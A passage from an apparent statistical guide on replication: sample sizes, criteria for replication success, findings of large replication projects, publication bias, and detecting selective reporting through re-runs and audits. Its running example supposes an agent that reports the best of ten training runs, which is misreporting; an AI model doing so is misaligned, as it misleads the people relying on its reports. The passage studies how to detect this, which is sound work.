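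Some replicators choose a sample size that can detect an effect smaller than the one reported. The Social Science Replication Project planned for 90% power to detect an effect 75% as large as the original and, if that replication failed, a larger one to detect an effect 50% as large. Simonsohn (2016), in *The 90x75x50 heuristic*, calls this noisy and wasteful. If the original study had 50 people per group and 50% power, the first replication would average 133 people per group, with a standard deviation of 50, because its size depends on chance in the original result. If the original was a false positive, the first replication would almost always fail and trigger the second, and the two together would use about 12 times the original sample.

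Simonsohn would make the replication's sample 2.5 times the original, regardless of the effect reported. If there is no effect, this gives about 80% power to show that any effect is too small for the original study to have reliably detected. FORRT recommends 4.5 times, for 95% power, because a replication that misses a real effect leads people to claim there isn't one. In its example, a study of 793 participants found a correlation of −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.01. Showing that the true effect lies outside that interval would take 108,218 participants, compared with 3,569 to show that the original sample was too small to have detected it.

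A reader who has a decision to make can often plan a replication around the smallest effect that would matter. If a company wouldn't adopt a training change that gains less than one point, its replication has to distinguish a one-point effect from zero. In the running example, that takes nine runs for 91% power. If the new estimate is significantly below one point, the company can drop the idea even if some smaller benefit is real.

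The right sample size for a replication also depends on the rule for judging its success. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) calculates the standard error needed for a chosen probability of meeting that rule.

### Rules for success and failure

Suppose an original study reports a gain of 2.2 points with a standard error of 1, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.028. A replication with 2.5 times as much data finds a gain of 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.63. Whether the replication succeeded depends on the criterion used to judge it.

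The most common rule requires *significance in the same direction* as the original. The new estimate is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so the replication fails. This rule uses only the new data, so an inflated original estimate doesn't make a pass more likely. But a small replication can fail even when the effect is real, and replications often have less statistical power than they appear to. Data Colada, a blog that Simonsohn writes with two colleagues, calculates that one in five replications claiming 80% power would actually have less than 50%.

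A *prediction interval* is the range in which the replication should fall 95% of the time if the two studies differ only by chance. Spence and Stanley (2016) show in *Prediction Interval* how to compute one from the original result and the two sample sizes before the replication starts. In the example it is 2.2 ± 1.96 × √(1² + 0.63²), or −0.1 to 4.5. The replication falls inside this interval and so succeeds, but a replication that found zero gain would have succeeded too. A more uncertain original finding is harder to contradict, as Errington and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, so a sender with noisy results benefits from this test.

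Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) compares the replication with what the original study could detect. The name comes from the idea that if a large telescope finds no planet, an astronomer who reported one using a small telescope probably didn't see it. The benchmark is the effect the original study had 33% power to detect, which here is 1.52 points. The replication counts as a failure if its estimate is significantly below that, which here means below about 0.48. Its estimate of 0.8 isn't a failure, but it isn't significantly above zero either. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* treats the method as two tests and requires a replication to pass both to support the original. By that standard, the replication is inconclusive and the receiver needs more data.

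A *Bayes factor* is the ratio of how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The *replication Bayes factor* compares an effect of zero with an effect like the one in the original study, allowing for that study's uncertainty. A gain of 0.8 is about 1.7 times as probable under an effect of zero as under an effect like the original, so the replication fails. The result depends on the original estimate, so if selection has inflated that estimate, data from a real but smaller effect can fit zero better than they fit the original claim.

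*Meta-analysis* combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The combined gain is (2.2 + 2.5 × 0.8)/3.5 = 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.53 and a p-value of 0.025, so the replication succeeds by this measure. But any luck or selection in the original also affects the average. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, examined 17 studies that SCORE was about to replicate. If each replication had twice the original sample, 13 of the 17 would count as successes even if the replication found an effect of exactly zero.

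*A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) introduced the *sceptical p-value*, which takes the opposite approach. It starts from a sceptic whose prior belief in a zero effect is just strong enough to make the original finding unconvincing, then measures how strongly the new data conflict with that belief. The original result here was barely significant, so even mild scepticism is enough to make it unconvincing. The replication would need to find a gain of about 4.0 points to succeed.

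### Thirteen verdicts on the same papers

The choice of criterion greatly affects how many papers count as replicated. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) ran SCORE's replications with new data and applied 13 criteria to 164 papers. The share that counted as replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. They couldn't apply every criterion to every paper, but each criterion covered at least 65.9% of the papers.

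These figures don't show which criterion is right, because nobody knows which of the original claims are true. In a simulation, the true effects are known. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021), in *How best to quantify replication success?*, simulated thousands of studies, some of real effects and some of effects close to zero, and replicated each with twice the sample size. The last column of the table shows how often the near-zero effects passed when only significant originals were published.

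| Criterion | Verdict in the example | Papers replicated, Tyner and colleagues | Near-zero effects that passed, Muradchanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Success | 74.8% | 40.5% |
| Small telescopes | Inconclusive | 69% | 51.7% |
| Prediction interval | Success | 51% | not tested |
| Replication Bayes factor | Failure | 50% | 9.8% |
| Significance, same direction | Failure | 49% | 6.2% |
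| Sceptical p-value | Failure | 49% | 4.7% |
| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | Failure | 28.6% | not tested |

The criterion at the bottom is strict because it treats the original estimate as exact. A replication also fails it by finding a much *larger* effect than the original, though that would be a poor reason to doubt that the effect exists. Meta-analysis is at the top partly because it counts the original result towards the verdict, and every original result in the sample was positive.

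The small telescopes method scored poorly in the simulation because every replication that didn't fail counted as a success, including the inconclusive ones. The result for meta-analysis is more worrying, since it passed 40.5% of near-zero effects when no null results were published, but only 10.5% when a quarter of them were. When at least a quarter were published, a Bayesian version of meta-analysis performed best of all the methods. Combining the original study with its replication is a good use of the data if the reader has reason to think the original wasn't selectively reported, but not if they suspect it was.

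A reader who chooses the criterion for a successful replication after seeing the results could describe much the same set of papers as mostly sound or mostly unsound. When the original results may have been selectively reported, the safest way to decide whether an effect exists is to use a rule that was fixed in advance and relies only on new data from a large enough sample.

Such a rule does not show whether the sender reported results selectively, and neither does a field's replication rate if it counts only significant original results. Vu notes that this rate is the same whether journals publish every null result or none, because null results are left out of the calculation. Detecting selection requires comparing what the sender reported with what the receiver found.

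### Catching the best of ten

In the running example, scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The receiver trains the model four more times, averages the scores, and flags the report if the gap between the reported score and this average is above 1.84 points. A short calculation gives the false-alarm probability *f* and the detection probability *d*.

Let μ be the true effect of the training change. An honest sender makes one run and reports it, so the reported gain is μ + *e*, where *e* is that run's noise. The average of the four fresh runs is μ + *ē*, where *ē* is their average noise. The gap is

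(μ + *e*) − (μ + *ē*) = *e* − *ē*.

The true effect cancels out of the gap, leaving only the errors. The variance of *e* (the square of its standard deviation) is 1, and the variance of *ē* is 1/4. The variances of independent errors add, so the gap has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118. A value drawn from a bell curve exceeds the average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. Here that distance is 1.645 × 1.118 = 1.84, so *f* is 5%.

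A selective sender makes ten runs and reports μ plus the largest of ten errors. The true effect cancels again, because it raised all ten runs equally. The largest of ten errors averages 1.54, with a standard deviation of 0.59. The gap therefore averages 1.54, and its standard deviation is √(0.59² + 0.5²), or 0.77. The threshold is (1.84 − 1.54)/0.77, or 0.39 standard deviations above that average. Treating the gap as a bell curve,

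*d* = 1 − Φ(0.39) ≈ 35%.

(The largest of ten errors doesn't follow a bell curve exactly. The exact figure is about 34%.)

The rule in the first section flagged a report whenever a single fresh run gave a lower result than the one reported. It caught 91% of selective reports but also flagged half the honest ones. Cutting false alarms to 5% means missing about two in three selective reports.

Adding fresh runs improves detection only up to a limit. At the same 5% false-alarm probability, the receiver catches 25% of best-of-ten reports with one fresh run and 35% with four, and would catch 40% with an unlimited number. With unlimited runs the receiver would know μ exactly, but an honest sender's single run would still sometimes land well above μ by chance. To keep false alarms at 5%, the receiver could flag only reports more than 1.645 points above μ, and the best of ten runs exceeds that threshold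 40% of the time.

Because μ cancels, the gap can't show whether the change works. To test that, the receiver checks whether the average of the same four runs is significantly above zero, which here means above 0.82. A useless change passes this test 5% of the time, and a change with a true effect of one point passes 64% of the time.

The cancellation depends on all ten runs testing the same change. If the agent tries ten different changes and reports the best, part of that change's lead may be real. That part will show up again in the fresh runs and make the gap smaller.

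The 5% also depends on how the receiver chooses which reports to check. Suppose honest senders each test a useless change once, and the receiver re-runs only the results that were significant at the one-sided 5% level. The rule then flags about 63% of those results because of regression to the mean. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, so they expected some decline for the same reason.

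### Averaging over several reports

Selective reporting is easier to detect across many reports from the same sender, because luck averages out but the advantage from selection remains. If the receiver checks ten reports, with four fresh runs each, the average gap for an honest sender has a standard deviation of 1.118/√10, or 0.35, and the 5% threshold drops to 0.58. A sender who always reports the best of ten still has an average gap of 1.54, which is nearly four of its own standard deviations above the threshold.

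| Reports checked | Threshold for the average gap | Chance of detecting best-of-ten reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.06 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.58 | over 99.9% |

The ten checks use 40 runs. Using all 40 on a single report would leave the detection probability at about 40%, so a receiver who suspects a sender should spread the runs over many reports.

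A high average gap is evidence about the sender's habits, but it doesn't identify which of the ten reports were selective. Detection is also less likely when the sender selects only occasionally. The chance of detection is about 73% if the sender selects in five of the ten reports, and about 11% if the sender selects in only one.

### Cherry-picked datasets

A sender can also choose among datasets. A new machine-learning method usually helps on some and hurts on others, and its inventor decides which to publish. Komiyama and Maehara (2018) prove in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* that demanding results on many datasets, though a natural safeguard, can make false claims easier to support. Suppose an inventor tries a method that makes no difference on average on 100 datasets and publishes the best 50 results. Those 50 average about 0.8 standard deviations above zero. A reader who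 takes them for a fair sample will calculate a standard error of 0.14, so the improvement looks more than five standard errors above zero.

A reader could correct for selective reporting by treating the published results as the best of everything the inventor tried. This correction requires knowing how many datasets the inventor had to choose from, and Komiyama and Maehara show that it is strict enough to reject many real improvements.

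They propose that an inspector should test the method on other datasets, chosen at random from the same population. If the sender published N_P results and the inspector obtained N_I, the test statistic is

Z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/N_P + 1/N_I),

with results measured in standard deviations. The inspector reports selection if Z is above 1.645. With one published result and four new ones, this is the same as the 1.84-point rule. With more results on both sides, the denominator shrinks, so the same exaggeration becomes easier to detect. Demanding more datasets therefore does help, provided someone checks.

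Komiyama and Maehara tested whether replication can detect selective reporting, using 66 real datasets on which gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, did better on average than logistic regression. Reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression made it look significantly better than the trees (p = 0.0026). An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

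Picking five from 66 is an extreme case. Under the test's assumptions, a sender who publishes the best five of ten exaggerates by about 0.74 standard deviations. An inspector with five datasets needs a difference of 1.04 standard deviations to detect exaggeration, so they would miss this more than half the time.

The test also requires both sides to agree on which datasets the claim covers. A sender whose method fails on a randomly drawn dataset can say that the method was meant only for data like the published examples. The receiver can prevent this by having the sender specify the population of datasets before anyone runs the check, much as Sekeres's editor fixes the list of analyses in advance.

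### When the replication may be at fault

A sender whose result fails to replicate can also object, sometimes rightly, that the replication changed something important or made a mistake. Tyner and colleagues ask how a replication today should handle a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. It could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original claim. FORRT mentions an experiment in which Germans valued a ten-year-old car, a 1987 Opel Kadett, in marks. Anyone repeating it now has to replace both the car and the currency.

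Replications of computational work have a similar problem. If the receiver's computers produce scores half a point lower than the sender's for reasons unrelated to the training change, the false-alarm probability for a single report rises from 5% to about 12%. For the average of ten reports, it rises to 41%, because averaging makes a constant difference between two setups as easy to detect as the effect of selection. The receiver should therefore first check for such a difference by repeating some of the reported runs with their original seeds.

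Replications may be worth doing even if they are themselves unreliable. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, model a community that tests many hypotheses, some true and some false. Researchers either test a new hypothesis or repeat a test of an old one. They judge each hypothesis by its tally, the number of published positive findings minus published negative ones. True hypotheses produce positive findings more often than false ones do, so the gap between their tallies tends to grow with repetition.

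In one scenario, original studies have 80% power but replications have only 50%, as might happen if the experiment takes skill that the replicators lack. Both have a 5% false-positive rate. A replication then fails for half of true hypotheses and 95% of false ones, so one failure multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. A 50% chance that the hypothesis is true drops to 34%. McElreath and Smaldino stress that a single failure is often entirely consistent with a true hypothesis. Three independent failures, however, would lower the probability to 13%. One success would raise it from 50% to 91%.

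They compare this with a scenario in which the replications are good but the original studies have 60% power and a 20% false-positive rate, as they might if researchers tried several analyses and kept the one that worked. This scenario does more damage, since the community needs more replications to reach the same confidence in a hypothesis. Hiding failed replications generally makes the record less accurate, even when the replications are weak. The risk of error is therefore a reason to repeat a failed replication rather than suppress or ignore it.

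The model treats every hypothesis as either true or false and assumes that replications fail independently. But three replications that use the same mistranslated questionnaire provide little more evidence than one. FORRT cites Boyce and colleagues, who found that repeating failed replications didn't change the outcome unless someone fixed an obvious weakness. This suggests that the failures weren't mainly bad luck, and that a receiver should change whatever looks suspect before trying again.

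Inviting the original researchers to help might remove some of these errors, but the evidence is mixed. In Many Labs 5, researchers repeated ten earlier replications using revised protocols that original authors had commented on, and the effects barely changed. In research on social priming, the influence of subtle cues on behaviour, Mac Giolla and colleagues found that having an original author on the replication team was the best predictor of success. Those authors may have supplied know-how missing from the published methods, or repeated the habits that inflated the first result.

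A *positive control* is an extra test that should give a positive result if the procedure works, whether or not the disputed claim is true. It can help show whether a replication failed because the effect is absent or because the experiment was faulty. In the running example, the receiver could also train with a change already known to add two points. If the known improvement appears and the agent's does not, the sender can't easily blame the receiver's setup.

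## What large replication projects found about selected results

A single replication can fail through bad luck or a faulty procedure, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Since 2011, large collaborations have repeated dozens or hundreds of published results at a time under a common protocol. Most of the original results had been selected for being positive, because authors and journals prefer positive findings. The replication teams avoided this selection by fixing their analyses in advance and reporting every outcome. Comparing the two sets of results shows how selected findings change when researchers measure them again and report everything.

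### How the projects chose what to repeat

The best-known project was in psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, reported on 100 studies that its 270 members had repeated with new data. (These were replications, despite the word "reproducibility" in the title.) The studies came from the 488 articles that three leading journals published in 2008. Coordinators offered articles to volunteers in small batches, in order of publication, which limited the teams' freedom to pick easy or suspicious targets. Teams took up 111 of the 158 articles offered and finished 100 replications in time. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in an article and tested one key result, which it named before collecting data.

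Camerer and colleagues (2016) avoided choosing among articles in laboratory economics. They repeated experiments from all 18 papers in two leading economics journals from 2011 to 2014 that reported laboratory experiments comparing separate groups of people, testing the most important statistically significant finding from each (Andrews and Kasy, 2019, *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*). The Social Science Replication Project of 2018, also led by Camerer, repeated 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015.

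Experiments in laboratory biology proved much harder to repeat. Errington and colleagues' project in preclinical cancer biology, which studies cells and animals before any trial in people, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to design a protocol without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors gave no help or didn't reply. The data needed to plan sample sizes were public for only four experiments. Once work began, about two thirds of the protocols needed changes, and the laboratories could make fewer than half of those changes. It's unknown whether the abandoned experiments would have replicated, and replication can't check a result when other laboratories can't follow the methods.

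The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) limited itself to three common laboratory methods so that many laboratories could take part. The laboratories repeated dozens of experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers, and fewer than half replicated, whichever of the project's criteria was used.

SCORE's replications cover the widest range of fields. The organisers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, with quotas to keep the journals and years in proportion, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams started on 198 and finished 164, testing 274 claims. They chose papers they had the skills and money to repeat, so the replicated papers weren't a random sample of the eligible ones. Some teams collected new data, and others found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. Independent reviewers checked each plan beforehand, as did at least one original author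 where any agreed to help.

### How often the results held up

The four projects in psychology, economics and the wider social sciences compare as follows when success means a significant result in the same direction as the original.

| Project | Results repeated | Succeeded | Size of the new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 positive results | 36% | Mean correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20 |
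| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 66% of the original, on average |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 44% of the original, on average, in the first round |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |

These rates are far below what the replications' sample sizes would suggest. The psychology replications had 92% power, on average, to detect the effects originally reported. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the 97 replications would have succeeded, but only 35 did. In SCORE, the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, but the success rate was 49.3% counting each paper once (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%) and 55.1% counting each claim once. *Time to adjust* (2020) reports a similar rate for earlier work in psychology, with 90 successes in 190 attempts across six major projects.

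The fall in effect size from 0.25 to 0.10 is larger than it may look, because the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. That share falls from about 6% to 1%. The new effect was smaller than the original in 80% of the SCORE papers where the teams could compare the two.

When Errington and colleagues repeated cancer biology experiments, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Of the original null results, 80% held up on a majority of the team's criteria, compared with 40% of the positive results. Selection for positive results would produce this gap, but null results are also easier to repeat, because a weak or clumsy experiment will usually find nothing.

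Results with stronger original evidence replicated much more often. In the psychology project, 63% of results with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 18% of those above 0.04. A result that only just reached significance is more likely to have depended on luck. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology, where original effects were weaker. Cognitive psychologists also more often test the same person under several conditions, which removes much of the noise.

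SCORE found less variation between fields. Its replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but chance could easily produce that difference with 24 economics papers and 13 education papers. Economics had a much higher rate than psychology in the earlier projects (61% against 36%) but a slightly lower one in SCORE (42.5% against 49%), which is a reason not to rank fields by such figures.

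For about 10% of SCORE's papers, the replication gave a significant result in the opposite direction to the original. Chance alone can't easily explain so many. If every true effect were zero, a two-sided 5% test would give a significant result in the wrong direction 2.5% of the time, and real effects in the original direction would make such results rarer. So some of the true effects in the replications probably ran the other way, either because the original study got the direction wrong or because something about the people, the setting or the data had changed.

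### Why the rate misses the file drawer

Disappointing results that researchers don't publish are known as the *file drawer*. A low replication rate doesn't measure how many there are, as a small example shows.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas once each, and 200 have a real effect. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate and 50% power, so the researchers will find 100 of the real effects and get 40 false positives. The other 860 results won't be significant. Replicators then repeat the 140 tests with significant results, using the same false-positive rate and 90% power. They confirm 90 of the real effects and two of the false ones, for a replication rate of 92/140, or 66%. The rate would be the same whether journals published all 860 nonsignificant results or none of them.

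Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, proves this for any mixture of true effects. Druckman, Berinsky and Yamamoto (2019), in *Why Replications Do Not Fix the Reproducibility Crisis*, reach the same result with a model that follows a study and its replication through peer review. A preference for positive results makes false and true positives more common in print by the same proportion, so the share of published positives that are false stays the same.

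The file drawer does affect the average size of published effects. The next table gives this average for the example, measured in standard errors of the original studies, assuming one-sided tests and real effects of equal size. The last two columns cover everything published, including any insignificant results.

| What researchers publish | Significant results | Real effects among them | Replication rate | Average published estimate | Average true effect |
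|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 140 | 100 | 66% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Only significant results | 140 | 100 | 66% | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| The best of ten tries, if significant | 521 | 200 | 38% | 2.52 | 0.63 |

Published estimates are right on average if every result is published, but about twice the true effects if only significant results are. The replication rate is the same in both cases, so a reform that got every result published would make the published record much more accurate without improving the replication rate.

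In the last row, researchers test each idea ten times and publish only the best result. This does lower the replication rate. Ten tries raise the chance that a useless idea reaches significance eightfold, from 5% to 40%, but can only double the chance for a real effect, from 50% to nearly 100%. False positives now outnumber real effects, and the published estimates average four times the truth. So selective reporting can cause a low replication rate if researchers test the same claim repeatedly. But the rate would also be low if researchers tested many ideas that were unlikely to be true, or if their original studies had little power.

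Druckman and colleagues point out that selection among the replications themselves also influences the rate. They asked political scientists how likely they would be to submit, recommend or publish various hypothetical papers. Respondents favored significant results by about 20 percentage points, and they favored replications that contradicted the original over those that agreed with it. Druckman and colleagues call the second preference "gotcha bias". In the example, if journals published all 48 failed replications but only half of the 92 successes, readers would see a replication rate of 49% instead of 66%. The large projects avoid this problem by reporting every replication they complete, but a set of replications gathered from journals may still be affected by it.

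### How low a rate to expect

The replicators' power targets are also a poor benchmark. As the previous section explained, a replication designed around the reported effect will have too little power on average, even if the original estimates are unbiased. Counting only significant original results makes the shortfall larger, because those estimates are inflated.

In Vu's numerical example, every original study measures the same real effect, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero, and nobody manipulates the results. Replicators aim for 90% power, but only 77% of the replications of significant results succeed. The rate is the same whether journals publish everything, publish only significant results, or publish insignificant results five times as readily as significant ones. In all three cases, the significant originals average 2.99 standard errors from zero, so the replicators choose samples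 that are too small to give 90% power for the true effect.

To see how much of the real shortfall this explains, Vu estimated the spread of true effects from the original studies alone, then calculated how the replications should turn out. The calculation assumes that researchers did not manipulate their analyses and that each replication measured exactly the same effect as its original.

| Project | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Predicted size of new effects, relative to original | Observed size |
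|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory economics | 60% | 61% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| *Nature* and *Science*, first round | 54% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Psychology | 55% | about 36% | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The close match in economics is partly luck. With 18 studies, chance typically moves the rate by 11 or 12 percentage points, so a fair amount of manipulation could go undetected. Vu also cautions that a prediction can fit even if other problems are present, although the 61% rate can be explained without them.

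In psychology, by contrast, power problems account for only about two thirds of the gap between the 92% target and the observed replication rate. The effects also shrank much more than they should have, so something else must have contributed. Repeated tries at the same claim would have this effect, and so would differences between the original experiments and the replications. The replication rate doesn't show which of these contributed.

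### Evidence of selection in the original results

Stronger evidence of selection comes from the share of original results that were positive. For 200 of SCORE's papers, the organisers recorded every claim they could identify, whether or not it was significant. Of 3,066 claims, 2,747 (89.6%) were significant. If researchers had reported every test they ran, a rate that high would require average power of about 90% even if every effect they looked for were real. If only half were real, no more than 52.5% of the tests could reach significance, however large the studies (the real half plus 5% of the rest). About half of SCORE's replications failed despite having plenty of power to detect the original effects, so it is hard to believe that researchers reported every test.

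The 89.6% overstates the problem somewhat, because a paper needed at least one positive result to enter SCORE's sample. It also doesn't show whether authors left out failed tests or journals turned down the papers that contained them.

Andrews and Kasy measured selection by comparing original studies with their replications. When two studies of the same size measure the same effect and both are reported whatever they find, a significant first study with an insignificant second should be as common as the reverse. If journals publish insignificant first studies only a tenth as often as significant ones, the first pattern will be ten times as common as the second among pairs whose first study was published. The ratio of the two patterns can therefore be used to estimate the strength of the selection, whatever the true effects are. Andrews and Kasy extend the argument to replications that are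 larger or smaller than the originals.

By one estimate, significant results in laboratory economics were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In psychology, results significant at the 5% level were over 100 times as likely to be published as those that missed the 10% level. A separate method, which uses only the original studies and tests whether estimates grow with their standard errors, gave similar results.

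These multiples partly reflect the replicators' own choices. Camerer's team deliberately took a significant finding from each paper, and most of the psychology teams did too, so published insignificant results had little chance of entering the data. The multiples therefore measure the combined selection by authors, journals and replicators, which is stronger than selection by authors and journals alone. Andrews and Kasy also studied published estimates of how minimum wages affect employment, where no replicator had chosen among the findings. In that literature, significant negative effects were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Publication practices differ between the fields, but the result suggests how much smaller the multiple can be without selection by replicators.

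Researchers who know how strongly results were selected can correct the original estimates. In economics, the corrected estimates were often smaller than the published ones and fairly close to what the replications found. The correction raised the number of confidence intervals that included zero from two to 12, out of 18, but the replications confirmed 11 of the 18 findings. Such a correction shows how little an original study proves by itself, and some of the findings it leaves in doubt will be real.

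The same estimates help explain why economics results replicated more often than psychology results. Selection was about equally strong in the two fields, but the true effects in psychology seem to have been smaller relative to the noise, averaging 0.41 standard errors compared with 0.81 in economics. These averages are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, psychology results failed more often because the effects were small for the precision of the studies, not because psychologists reported more selectively.

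### How many of the original claims were wrong

Selection can make a sound literature look unreliable. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (Hung and Fithian, 2019) shows this with simulated studies that all measure the same real effect. In one case, the effect equals one standard error, each replication is exact and the same size as its original, and only significant originals are published. Fewer than 1% of the published claims have the wrong direction, yet 83% of the replications fail to confirm them. Selection alone could also produce the psychology project's other widely quoted figures, such as the 83% of effects that were smaller in the replications.

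Hung and Fithian therefore estimated the share of false claims directly from the original p-values. If an effect is zero, a significant p-value is as likely to fall between 0.025 and 0.05 as below 0.025, while real effects tend to give smaller values. Of the 68 significant psychology results that suited the method, 11 had p-values between 0.025 and 0.05. If all 11 came from effects that were zero or in the opposite direction to the one reported, about 11 more should fall below 0.025. That gives an estimate of 22 false claims out of 68, or 32%, with an upper confidence bound of 47%.

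This estimate is meant to err on the high side, because some of those 11 effects are probably real and because it counts real but negligible effects as errors. It is still much lower than the share of replications that failed, which was 64%. For results with an original p-value below 0.005, the estimated share of false claims is only 7%.

The method assumes that significant results were equally likely to be published whatever their p-value. Researchers who adjust an analysis until it barely reaches significance would violate this assumption and leave a cluster of p-values just under 0.05. Hung and Fithian saw no cluster, although 68 values are too few to rule out a small one. Always reporting the best of ten tries wouldn't leave a cluster, but it would bias the estimate only slightly. Among useless ideas that reached significance, about 44% would have p-values in the upper half of the significant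 range instead of 50%.

They also tested whether each replication conflicted with its original. Without allowing for selection, 18 of 46 pairs (39%) differed by more than chance would explain. After allowing for it, 7 pairs did (15%), and after a further correction for making 46 comparisons, 5 did (11%). Selection thus explains most of the apparent conflict, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. If every replication had measured exactly the same effect as its original, only about 5% of pairs should have differed before the last correction, rather than 15%.

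The share of true effects that shrank is much less certain. The lower estimate is 35%, but the data are compatible with anything from 11% to 100%. Many of the original studies were too imprecise to determine whether the effect had changed. An original result close to the significance threshold is especially uninformative, because either a large true effect or a small one overestimated by chance could have produced it.

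### Averages of many published studies

A meta-analysis averages all the published studies of a question, which reduces the effect of chance but not of selection. In the earlier example, publishing only significant results gave an average of 2.33 standard errors when the true average was 1.18. Ten times as many studies, filtered in the same way, would give the same overestimate, but it would look more precise.

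Multi-laboratory replications can test for selective reporting in real research. Many laboratories run the same experiment to one preregistered plan and report every result, so the combined estimate is precise and isn't biased by selective reporting. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared meta-analyses with replications of this kind for 15 psychological effects. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15, and the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average. Three statistical methods for correcting publication bias did little to reduce the difference.

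Selective reporting is an obvious possible reason why the replications found smaller effects than the meta-analyses, but it may not be the only one. A meta-analysis combines studies with different procedures and participants, whereas a multi-laboratory project usually repeats one procedure. If that procedure happens to produce a weak version of the effect, the replication will give a smaller estimate even if every earlier result was reported. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 15 comparisons in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. They argue that the discrepancy is still unexplained and regard both methods as informative. Whatever the cause, the average of the published studies was a poor guide to what a new, fully reported experiment would find, which is a reason for a receiver to be cautious about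 a set of favourable studies.

### Reproducible, robust or replicable

SCORE's three kinds of re-run covered overlapping samples of claims, so its organisers could test whether results that passed one check tended to pass the others. If they did, someone judging a result could run the easiest check and skip the rest. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found little sign that they did. The three correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

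Whether a claim received a robustness reanalysis depended partly on whether its original analysis had been reproducible, so the estimated correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong. Noise also weakens all such correlations, because a replication can fail by chance.

The checks can disagree for good reason, because reproducing a result from shared data depends on careful record-keeping, which has little to do with whether chance favored the result in the original sample. In SCORE, education had the highest estimated replication rate of any field (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%). Economics, where many journals require authors to share data and code, had a reproduction rate of 70% and the lowest replication rate (43%). The confidence intervals are wide, especially for education. Even so, these data don't support treating tidy files as a sign of a sound finding.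 Other possible signs of credibility were also only weakly related to the three measures, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08.

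## How often to re-run

Re-runs take time and computing, so a receiver can usually check only some of the reports it relies on. That may be enough to keep senders honest, provided they know a check is possible and lose something if the re-run doesn't reproduce their result.

### The rate at which honesty pays

The *audit probability*, p, is the chance that the receiver re-runs a given report. Suppose selective reporting gains the sender G, in money, prestige or anything else the sender values. If the receiver flags the report, the sender loses that gain and incurs a penalty L. The test has a detection probability d and a false-alarm probability f, which the receiver can calculate as in the best-of-ten example.

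An honest sender has no extra gain to lose, and pays the penalty only when the receiver checks the report and raises a false alarm. Its expected payoff is −pfL. The receiver catches a selective sender with probability pd, so that sender's expected payoff is

G(1 − pd) − pdL.

Honesty pays at least as well as selection when −pfL is at least this large. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

p ≥ G / [dG + (d − f)L].

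In the running example, the receiver averages the results of four fresh runs, and the test flags 35% of best-of-ten reports and 5% of honest ones. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 10, the audit probability must be at least 1/(0.35 + 0.30 × 10), or about 30%. At four runs per check, the receiver does an average of 1.2 fresh runs per report. An honest sender is penalized on 1.5% of its reports and so loses an average of 0.15 per report.

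If the penalty is too small, the sender benefits from selection even when the receiver re-runs every report. Since p can't exceed 1, the penalty must be at least (1 − d)G/(d − f), which is 2.17 in the example. The required rate also rises with the sender's gain from selection. If that gain were 2 instead of 1, the receiver would have to re-run 54% of reports.

### Better tests or heavier penalties

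The receiver can lower the required rate by improving the test or raising the penalty, but these have very different effects on honest senders. Throughout this table, the gain is 1 and the false-alarm probability is 5%.

| Detection probability | Penalty | Lowest audit probability that deters | Chance that an honest sender pays the penalty | Average cost to an honest sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
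| 35% | 10 | 30% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 10 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 10 | 11% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
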